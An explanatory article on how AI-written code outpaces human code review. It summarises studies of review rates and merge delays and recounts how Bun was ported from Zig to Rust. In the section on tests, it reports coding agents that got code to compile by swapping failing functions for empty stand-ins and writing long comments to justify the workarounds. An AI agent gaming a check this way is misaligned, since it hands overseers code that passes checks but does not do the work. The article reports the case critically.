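When developers use AI to produce more code, there is more to review. At one company that doubled its output per developer, the share of pull requests with any comment from a human reviewer fell by almost half. Across several hundred other companies, the average pull request took about three and a half days longer to merge.

### How much code AI now writes

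In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. Google put the share at 75 percent of its new code in April 2026. Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they benefit from reporting high numbers. Neither figure shows how much people changed the code before merging it, or how closely anyone read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of a company that sells software to other businesses. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. The label was rare before June 2025 but appeared on about 90 percent of pull requests by April 2026. None of the researchers worked for the company, and they could not see how it decided which pull requests to label.

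At an AI company, some of this code trains new models or tests whether they are safe. Suppose Claude writes a test of whether a new model will help with a cyberattack, and a bug makes the test record every crashed run as a refusal. The new model would look safer than it is. A human reviewer could notice the bug before the company relies on the result. Other checks might also catch it, but AI may have written some of them.

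In a June 2026 talk reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more. She said the bottlenecks were now verification, code review and security.

### A simple model of review capacity

A short calculation shows when a team will fall behind:

review hours needed = lines submitted ÷ lines read per hour

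If review requires more hours than reviewers have, unreviewed code builds up in a queue, which keeps growing until review requires less time or reviewers have more.

Consider a team of ten developers, with the following assumptions:

- Each developer changes 5,200 lines a month at first and 12,500 after taking up AI. These are roughly the averages at He and colleagues' company in early 2025 and April 2026.
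- One colleague reads every line once, at 400 lines an hour. This is the speed Smart Bear recommended, on doubtful evidence.
- Each developer has 14 hours a month for reviewing, about the average in the 2018 study at Google.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines submitted per month | 52,000 | 125,000 |
| Review hours needed | 130 | 312.5 |
| Review hours available | 140 | 140 |
| Hours added to the queue each month | 0 | 172.5 |

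The team can respond in three ways.

After one month, the queue holds 172.5 hours of reading, which would take the team more than five weeks to clear even with no new submissions. After three months, it holds nearly four months' work.

The ten developers could each spend 31 hours a month (about seven hours a week) on review instead of 14. Hiring more developers who also write code with AI at the same rate would make the queue longer, because each would add 31 hours of review a month and do only 14. The team would need people who mainly review and know the program well enough to do it.

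To keep up in 140 hours, the developers could read all the code less closely, at almost 900 lines an hour. Alternatively, they could read 45 percent of it at the old speed and approve the rest unread.

Long waits and extra review hours are easy to see in a company's records, but shallow reading is not.

The model is crude. It counts lines, which Clara's review showed to be a poor guide to the work involved, and it assumes that work arrives evenly. In practice, a team that needs 130 of its 140 hours will still have a queue after a busy week.

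### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
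|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The typical pull request also grew, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

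AI probably did not cause the whole increase. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

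Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories (separately stored bodies of code) created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the 12 percent rise could be due to chance. The difference may be because working on older code requires more understanding of how its parts fit together, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain it too.

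The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages in the table cover the same periods, the number with written comments from a person rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

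The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change closely and approve it without comment because they found nothing wrong. But if reviewers had read the extra changes just as closely, they would normally have found more to comment on, unless the code had improved. The company seems to have coped mainly by having people read less of the code and using AI tools to review the rest.

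Pull requests labelled as AI-authored also took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after the researchers adjusted for size. They received about 9 percent more human comments too, so people who did engage with AI-generated code evidently did not approve it without scrutiny.

The company's overall waiting times hid this delay. Before the target, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit (saved set of changes) to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were merged without such comments.

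### Why few reverts do not prove understanding

While human review was declining, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. As He and colleagues argue, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that reviewers understood what they approved.

A low revert rate may reflect good code rather than good review, because nobody needs to revert correct AI-generated code, even if nobody has read it.

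Developers also have to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and they often fix it another way. If Clara had approved the line that always orders 100 units, the shop would have run short of any product with a minimum of 250. Someone might have discovered this weeks later and corrected the calculation in a new pull request. The shop would have lost sales, but the revert rate would not have changed.

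The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. By one of the researchers' estimates, AI use multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.8 and their reverts by 1.4. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs was multiplied by 2.6. The data did not include the company's records of reported bugs, so the researchers could not tell whether these pull requests fixed old bugs or new ones in AI-generated code. They also identified fixes partly from pull request titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

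Pull requests with the AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts (pull requests that undo earlier work) than others by the same author, perhaps because developers have little need for AI when they undo a change. The result does not measure how often AI-labeled pull requests were later undone, although it is easy to misread that way.

To look for hidden faults, He and colleagues checked whether a developer whose pull request was merged opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests, but the developers also opened new features 4.8 points more often. The researchers concluded that these developers were busier in general, not especially with repairs. The check leaves out fixes by other developers, and even its longer version covered only two weeks.

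Open-source projects provide some further evidence that quality has held up. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular projects needed no more follow-up work per line than people's in the 90 days after merging. This may be because the agents wrote cautious code or because people gave them small, well-specified tasks. Projects also reverted some agents' changes considerably more often than others', so an average across agents can mislead a team that uses only one.

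The company's records cannot show whether reviewers understood the changes they approved. Measuring this would require a comprehension test, such as asking reviewers to find planted faults.

### Longer waits across hundreds of companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied a much larger group of companies. They used data from 2021 to March 2026 on more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the researchers compared each company before and after it adopted AI tools.

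| Measure | Change after companies adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average time from submission to merging | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed tasks and features | No significant change |

TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submission to merging rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. This includes nights, weekends and days when nobody looked at the change, so it does not show how long reviewers spent reading. A few pull requests that sat untouched for months could also raise the average considerably.

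These companies seem to have responded differently from the one He and colleagues studied. They waited longer and put more people on review, and the averages show no sign that people commented less. Pull requests rose by 23 percent and comments on each by 35 percent, so total comments rose by about 66 percent. AI tools wrote 23 percent of review comments by March 2026, but even if they had written none before, people's own comments would have increased by roughly 27 percent.

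Reviewers also sent back almost twice the share of pull requests for correction. They may have been reading more carefully, the code may have contained more mistakes, or both. The totals are not enough to tell which. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI-generated code improves enough to need less manual review, but Infobae notes that their data do not yet show such an improvement.

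The last result in the table is about how quickly companies closed tasks and larger features in tracking systems such as Jira, although some headlines describe it as a lack of new software releases. The researchers found no change in the size or complexity of these tasks, which makes it less likely that companies were completing fewer but more ambitious ones. The result for speed was not statistically significant, but it is still compatible with a small increase.

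An earlier account of the research was more positive about review. Jellyfish described a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and said its own data showed pull requests moving faster. Press accounts of the later version focus on coding agents, while the preliminary version covered AI coding tools more generally. Agents may have caused delays that earlier tools did not, but the sample also changed, which could explain the difference instead.

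### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched AI users with similar developers. They counted commits, projects and releases (versions published for people to use).

Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer, brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The number of projects rose by only 50 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent.

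The 180 and 30 percent figures may not cover the same tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how autonomous agents affect releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. The figures for interactive agents alone are easier to compare. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that these agents raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

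Most of that drop comes before any reviewer is involved. Developers may have discarded much of the generated code, combined it into large pull requests or merged it without opening one. The smaller drop, from 65 to 20 percent, comes after a pull request is opened, and that stage includes testing and decisions about when to publish as well as review. The number of releases is also a coarse measure, since a team can put twice as many changes into each release without releasing more often.

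Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak link, meaning that human work AI does not speed up limits the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement.

A standard production formula shows what 0.25 implies. Let *A* stand for AI effort and *H* for human effort, and assume for illustration that they carry equal weight:

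output = (½ × *A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × *H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* alone raises output to about 1.21, and no further increase in *A* alone can raise it above about 1.26. A team in this position would gain more from relieving its human bottleneck than from generating more code.

The formula does not identify which human task is the bottleneck. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. Faster review would not make people want an app.

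IT Brew reports that 85 percent of the 1,528 software professionals in a GitLab survey agreed that AI had shifted the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes the same shift in her team at Google. GitLab sells tools for reviewing and releasing code, and Google sells AI coding tools, so both gain customers if companies worry about this bottleneck. The survey shows that the complaint is common among the people GitLab reached, but it doesn't measure how long they spend reviewing or how much they miss.

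### Whether anyone reviews agents' pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report that 61 percent of coding agents' pull requests received no review. They examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they predate the current agents.

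Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no recorded comments, but they acknowledge that a maintainer could have read and approved the code without commenting. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) counted formal reviews as well as comments in the same collection. It found that 39.7 percent of the pull requests had a comment or formal review from an account other than the author's. Only 24.2 percent had a formal review.

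Even this stricter count can miss developers who read the code carefully. Three of the five agents (Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them. GitHub treats that developer as the author, and developers cannot approve their own pull requests. Someone who merged an agent's code this way would leave no review, whether they had studied every line or read none of it.

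The 61 percent should also be compared with human work, which Duma and colleagues did in the projects where their data included pull requests by both agents and people.

| | All agents' pull requests | Agents' pull requests in shared projects | People's pull requests in shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Comments only from AI tools | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
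| Comments from at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In shared projects, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to have a recorded review, and people took part in reviewing both about equally often. The high overall figure of 61 percent comes from the other projects, where 74 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The researchers had no human pull requests from those projects for comparison. The overall figure is therefore evidence that much agent-written code enters public projects without visible review, but not that developers neglect it because an agent wrote it.

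In shared projects, 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2 percent on people's pull requests. Some of the remaining comments did not evaluate the code either, because the researchers also counted remarks such as "thanks" as human review. The 30 percent with human participation is therefore an upper limit on the share with written human evaluation.

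Agarwal and colleagues also studied public GitHub projects but reached a less favourable conclusion about agents. They found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to be reviewed, although the gap narrowed over time. The two studies selected projects differently, which may explain the disagreement.

Agents' pull requests in public projects also tend to merge sooner than people's, unlike the AI-labelled ones at He and colleagues' company. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that agents' changes may be smaller in scope and so easier to assess. Pull requests by Copilot, Cursor and Devin still received significantly more comments than people's.

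Projects appear to review agents' changes selectively. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged some pull requests without review, 25 percent of agents' bug fixes had no review, compared with 41 percent of refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and 69 percent of changes to tests. For people's pull requests, the rate ranged only from 8 to 14 percent across types of change.

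It makes sense for reviewers with limited time to concentrate on riskier changes, but spending less time reviewing tests is questionable, because reviewers sometimes rely on tests instead of reading a large change. A test that expects the wrong result will also fail when someone corrects the code.

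## Ways of checking code without reading all of it

In May 2026, AI agents took 11 days to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised the agents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he explains how he used tests, the Rust compiler and AI reviewers to check far more code than he could have read in that time. These checks exposed thousands of mistakes before the new code was merged, but missed at least 19 faults.

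Many teams now receive more code than they can read, though few merge a million lines at once. Teams disagree about how much of this code a person still has to understand.

### Three positions on what people must understand

Agarwal and colleagues collected the arguments from 1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit threads, whose writers include developers, engineering bloggers and companies that sell AI tools. An LLM labelled the relevant passages, and the researchers used them to build a theory of how AI changes code review. The essays they cite range from Jain's *How to kill the code review* to Foster's *Why AI will never replace human code review*. The study doesn't count how many people hold each view, and it probably gives too much weight to early adopters and vendors.

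Some practitioners think a person must understand every change. One wrote, "If it is not understood, it is not owned." Careful reading gives reviewers a mental model of the code, which the team needs the next time something breaks. Agarwal and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which hurried reviews leave people knowing less about the code, so their next reviews are worse. Reviewers also can't easily tell whether a change is harmless without understanding it, even if it is as small as the one-line edit that made `units_to_order` return 100.

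The main objection is the time required, since the team of ten described earlier has less than half of what it would need to read everything once. Even experienced reviewers do not always meet this standard.

Another proposal is that reviewers should concentrate on understanding the design, the specification and the risky parts of the code. Reviewers have limited attention, and reading a help text as carefully as the payment code leaves less of it for the payment code. A mistake in the specification also affects everything built on it. However, Agarwal and colleagues argue that reviewers who concentrate on the overall design lose their understanding of the details, even if they are fully attentive.

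The third position is that machine checks can replace most reading. A computer can run every test on every change, while people often miss errors. In the experiment on assertions, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect ones. A good set of automatic checks may therefore catch more than a reviewer who skims and approves. But these checks cover only what someone thought to check, and practitioners complain that AI reviewers comment on style while missing faults that appear only under heavy use.

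These positions partly reflect different goals. It may be enough to know that a script works if it will run only once. A team that will maintain an invoicing system for ten years also needs people who can repair it, even if the system passes its tests now.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What goes in | What it can establish | What a person must still understand |
|---|---|---|---|
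| Smaller changes | The same code in smaller pieces | Nothing by itself, but each piece is easier to read | Every piece, and how the pieces fit together |
| Review effort set by risk | Changes and a rule for rating their risk | That someone reviewed the changes rated as risky | Those changes, and what makes a change risky |
| Tests | Inputs and expected results | That the program gives those results for those inputs | Whether the expected results are right, and what the tests leave out |
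| Formal proof | Code and a precise specification | That the code meets the specification for every allowed input | Whether the specification describes what people need |
| AI reviewer | A change and some context | Possible faults | Whether each comment is right, and what the reviewer may have missed |
| Structural view | Code turned into a diagram | Which parts depend on which | What the parts do |

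### Smaller changes and risk ratings

Splitting a change into smaller ones does not reduce the total amount of reading, and it can hide faults in how the pieces work together. Suppose one pull request changes `units_to_order` to return a number of boxes, while another, read by a different reviewer, still treats the result as a number of single units. Each looks correct on its own, but the shop orders three units when it needs three boxes.

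Rating changes by risk reduces the amount of code people have to read. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues would require a lead engineer to review any code that touches security, authentication or core data. Another would send routine changes through automatic checks alone. Practitioners disagree about whether such policies speed up review. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the policy, because requiring a person to approve every change adds delay, while requiring approval only for important changes can reduce it.

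Whether the policy catches more faults depends on how well the team rates risk. Suppose the team of ten submits code with 100 faults in a month. Using invented detection rates, suppose also that the team has time either to read all the code at more than twice the recommended speed and find 35 percent of the faults, or to read 45 percent of the code carefully and find 60 percent of the faults in that part.

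| What the team reads | Faults in that code | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, quickly | 100 | 35 |
| A random 45 percent, carefully | 45 | 27 |
| The 45 percent rated riskiest, carefully | 80 | 48 |

Under these assumptions, careful reading finds more only if the selected code contains at least 59 of the 100 faults. A team could check its ratings by carefully reviewing a random sample of the changes it rated as routine. The damage a fault could do also matters, since missing one fault in payment code may be worse than missing ten in help texts.

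### Tests that accept wrong code and reject correct code

A test for `units_to_order` might check that it returns 15 when 50 units are in stock, 45 are sold and the minimum is 20. A function that always returned 15 would also pass. More tests would rule out that function, but testing every combination of inputs is impractical.

Correct code can also fail a test. Suppose a test of `products_to_order` passes only if the function lists the products in a particular sequence. A new version that finds the same products but lists them in a different sequence would fail, even if the sequence doesn't matter to the shop.

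This happened during the Bun port, where one test gave the program a settings file with 25,000 nested tables and expected it to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. According to *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), the developers adjusted tests of this kind shortly before merging. An outsider produced this analysis using AI agents, so its details need some caution. Adjusting the test was reasonable, but somebody had to understand the test's purpose to know that the code was right and the test was out of date.

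An agent can also satisfy an automatic check without doing what the developer wanted. When Sumner asked for all parts of Bun to compile, the agents replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

### Formal proof against a specification

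A formal proof shows that code meets a specification for every allowed input, including those nobody thought to test. One specification for `units_to_order` is that the stock after delivery must be at least the minimum:

stock − sold + result ≥ minimum

The function stores stock − sold as `left`, so there are two cases to prove:

- If `left` is below the minimum, the function returns minimum − `left`. The stock after delivery is `left` + (minimum − `left`), which equals the minimum.
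- Otherwise, the function returns zero. The stock stays at `left`, which is already at least the minimum.

One of these cases must apply, so the function always meets the specification. But a function that ordered 1,000 units too many would meet it too. The proof also can't show that another part of the program has already subtracted the day's sales from `stock`. Someone still has to notice what the specification leaves out, and people's difficulty with wrong assertions suggests that they can miss such omissions even when reading a short formal statement.

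Compilers can prove narrower properties automatically. In ordinary Rust code, known as safe Rust, the compiler rejects programs that could use memory after releasing it or release it twice. It does this without running the program or needing a separate specification. Sumner says these two mistakes, along with forgetting to release memory, accounted for a large share of the bugs on a list from the Zig version.

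The guarantee has exceptions. About 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the developer must make sure that some of the rules are followed. A mistake there can affect code outside the block. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a GitHub issue about a function that could leave a reference to memory that was no longer valid, even though ordinary code could call the function as if it were safe. The proposed fix was to mark the function as `unsafe`, which would make callers responsible for using it correctly.

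### How developers respond to AI reviewers

Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner's claim that CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, finds about 82 percent of planted bugs with a false positive rate of 15 percent. They present this as an opinion and don't specify what the 15 percent is a share of. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty. If the tool flags 15 percent of sound changes, developers will see about eight correct warnings and 13 or 14 false ones. If 15 percent of its warnings are false, they will see only one or two false ones. In both cases, the tool would miss about two of the faulty changes.

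*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers responded to 54,713 review comments by three agents in 341 public Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved if somebody marked the discussion as resolved on GitHub.

| Agent | Comments | Resolved | Main subjects of resolved comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | Other ways to solve the problem (22%), documentation (20%), missing or wrong behaviour (18%) |
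| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | Missing or wrong behaviour (88%) |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | Missing or wrong behaviour (89%) |

A resolved comment was not necessarily correct, because a developer can close a discussion without changing anything. The agents also commented on different things. Across all three, developers acted on about 67 percent of comments about how the code worked and 74 percent of those about making it easier to maintain. Copilot's lead over Cursor may therefore reflect what it commented on as much as the quality of its comments. An earlier study by Goldman and colleagues found that 30 to 40 percent of LLM-generated comments were resolved, so the rate evidently varies widely between settings.

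The strongest predictor of whether developers acted on a comment was whether it included a suggested code change that they could apply directly. Developers acted on 75.5 percent of comments with a suggested change and 64.6 percent of those without. After allowing for features such as length and clarity, the odds that developers acted on a comment were 1.62 times as high if it included a suggested change. They were slightly less likely to act on longer comments and only slightly more likely to act on clearer ones. Together, these features predicted little. Given one comment that developers acted on and one that they didn't, the researchers' model would correctly identify which was which 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

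Applying a suggested change takes less work than writing a fix, which would explain the effect of suggested changes. It may also take less thought. The study did not test whether developers understood the suggestions they applied or whether the code improved.

To find out why some comments remained unresolved, the researchers read 470 discussions in which the pull request's author had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In another 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the agent was wrong. In one case, which the researchers counted separately as a missed fix, an agent warned about a problem that the code already handled four lines earlier. These numbers do not give a false alarm rate, because only 7 percent of unresolved comments received any reply.

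The most active fifth of developers in each project wrote 81 of the 112 replies about deliberate decisions (72 percent), compared with 60 percent of all replies in the sample. The difference is modest, but it makes sense that people who know a project well are better at recognising its deliberate choices. The paper's summary mistakenly presents the 72 percent as the share of comments that these developers rejected because a choice was deliberate.

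The study also can't show what the agents missed, because nobody knows how many faults the code contained.

### When the author and reviewer make the same mistakes

Teams can run several AI reviewers on the same change, but this helps only if they miss different faults. Suppose a set of changes contains ten faults and each reviewer finds 80 percent of them. One reviewer misses two faults. If a second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first's, the two together miss an average of 0.4 (10 × 0.2 × 0.2).

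Now suppose that half of the faults come from something the model consistently gets wrong, so every copy of it misses them. Two reviewers would leave an average of 5.2 faults (the five shared ones plus 5 × 0.2 × 0.2), and 100 reviewers would still leave five.

For example, a model might take "order by the box when stock is low" to mean that the shop should order one box, and write `return 100`. Another copy of the model, given the same description, could easily read it the same way and approve the code. A different model might not, but it could still misread an unclear description. A test based on the shop's actual stock needs would be more likely to expose the fault.

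Sumner told each AI reviewer to assume the code was wrong and gave it a separate context, so it could not see the reasoning of the copy that wrote the code. This makes a reviewer less likely to follow the same reasoning but does not remove errors that both copies learned in training.

### Showing structure instead of lines

A diagram of a program can help a reviewer see what a change might affect. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Chou and colleagues in which 16 people used an interface that displayed agent-generated projects as graphs. The interface could shift their understanding towards how components relate to each other.

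Such a graph would have helped Clara find the code for the second supplier by showing that two parts of the program used `units_to_order`, but it would not have revealed that `return 100` could order too few units. Similarly, people in the earlier canvas experiment finished sooner but marked the relevant lines less accurately. A structural view may therefore be most useful for deciding which code to read.

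### How long it would take to read the Bun port

The final pull request added 1,009,272 lines, nearly twice as many as the original code without its comments. At the speeds recommended for human reviewers, reading would take this long:

| Code | 300 lines an hour | 400 lines an hour | 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zig code (535,496 lines) | 1,785 hours | 1,339 hours | 1,071 hours |
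| Lines added (1,009,272) | 3,364 hours | 2,523 hours | 2,019 hours |

At 400 lines an hour and 40 hours a week, one person would need about 63 weeks to read the added lines. To finish within the 11 days, they would have had to read more than 3,800 lines an hour, day and night.

The evidence for these recommended speeds is weak. Someone who knew the original could probably read a close translation faster, but would have to read both versions to check that they matched.

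### How Sumner checked it

Before the agents translated anything, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and the result became a written guide. Agents also made a list of how long each stored value needed to stay in memory. Other agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner also read over them.

He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before running it on all of them. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once.

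The AI reviewers found serious faults in code that compiled. In one case, the program gave a library a piece of memory to release later, but then released it before the library had finished with it. The library would then have used the invalid memory and released it a second time. A reviewer caught this before the merge.

The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed in groups. The next step was to run Bun's existing tests, which worked on both versions because they were written in another language, TypeScript. On one system, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually all the tests passed on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and reports that the team skipped or deleted none.

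He also read a lot of the code himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting each case by hand. According to michaellady, no person formally approved the pull request.

### What went wrong later

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things that worked until a change broke them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

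One involved an assertion that also added a file to a list. The program always ran that line in Zig, but in Rust the agents used a form of assertion that the compiler removes from the version given to users, so in that version the file was never added. This broke a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits its code, although the version that developers use for testing still worked. The two lines looked almost the same, so a reader comparing them would have had to know this difference between the languages to spot the fault.

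Other faults were easier to see. One value was set to 64 where the original used 2,048, and a comment beside it described it as a stand-in, so a person reading that line might well have asked about it. The change reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that remain in the last Zig version, according to Sumner, although some of the fixes came from work after the translation. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so outside evidence is useful. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, tested both versions with the same script. Memory use in the Zig version grew until the system stopped the program, but in the Rust version it peaked at about 118 megabytes.

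The Rust version also soon had many users. Anthropic began using it in Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. Bun (2026) released the first stable Rust version on 20 August. A release two weeks later fixed 202 issues, but some of these may have been old bugs or feature requests, so that number does not measure how many faults the port introduced.

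The 19 regressions amount to one for every 53,000 added lines. This rate is a minimum, because it includes only faults found by July, before the stable release. It also doesn't show how many faults a human translation would have introduced.

Fixes written by agents also needed checking. Within about two days of the merge, the team addressed 36 security problems, though michaellady does not claim that the port caused them. The team rejected three automatic fixes, two of which introduced new memory faults and one of which did not close the security hole.

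### What the port shows about replacing human reading

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, objects that Bun's tests had missed many bugs in the Zig code and so could not justify merging a million unreviewed lines. He had fallen out with Sumner, and he ignores both the AI reviewers and the code Sumner read when he calls the lines "unreviewed", but his objection is serious. Passing the old tests showed that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases they covered, but gave little evidence about other cases.

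Sumner's best answer is that the compiler covered much of what the tests had missed, since many of the old bugs were memory errors that safe Rust prevents. The regressions were mostly in code that followed Rust's rules but behaved slightly differently from the original in situations the tests did not cover. As michaellady suggests, the team could have looked for such differences by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

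The port was also unusually well suited to automatic checking because the old program defined what the new one should do and a large set of tests already existed. When a team asks an agent for a new feature, neither is available, and somebody still has to decide what the feature should do in unusual cases.

The port still needed people who understood Bun. Sumner had written its first version and could recognise when the agents were going wrong. He chose a close translation partly so that the team could still maintain the code, and he says that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. If so, the team could keep most of the mental model it had built over the years. A team whose agents write a new program of the same size would start without such a model.
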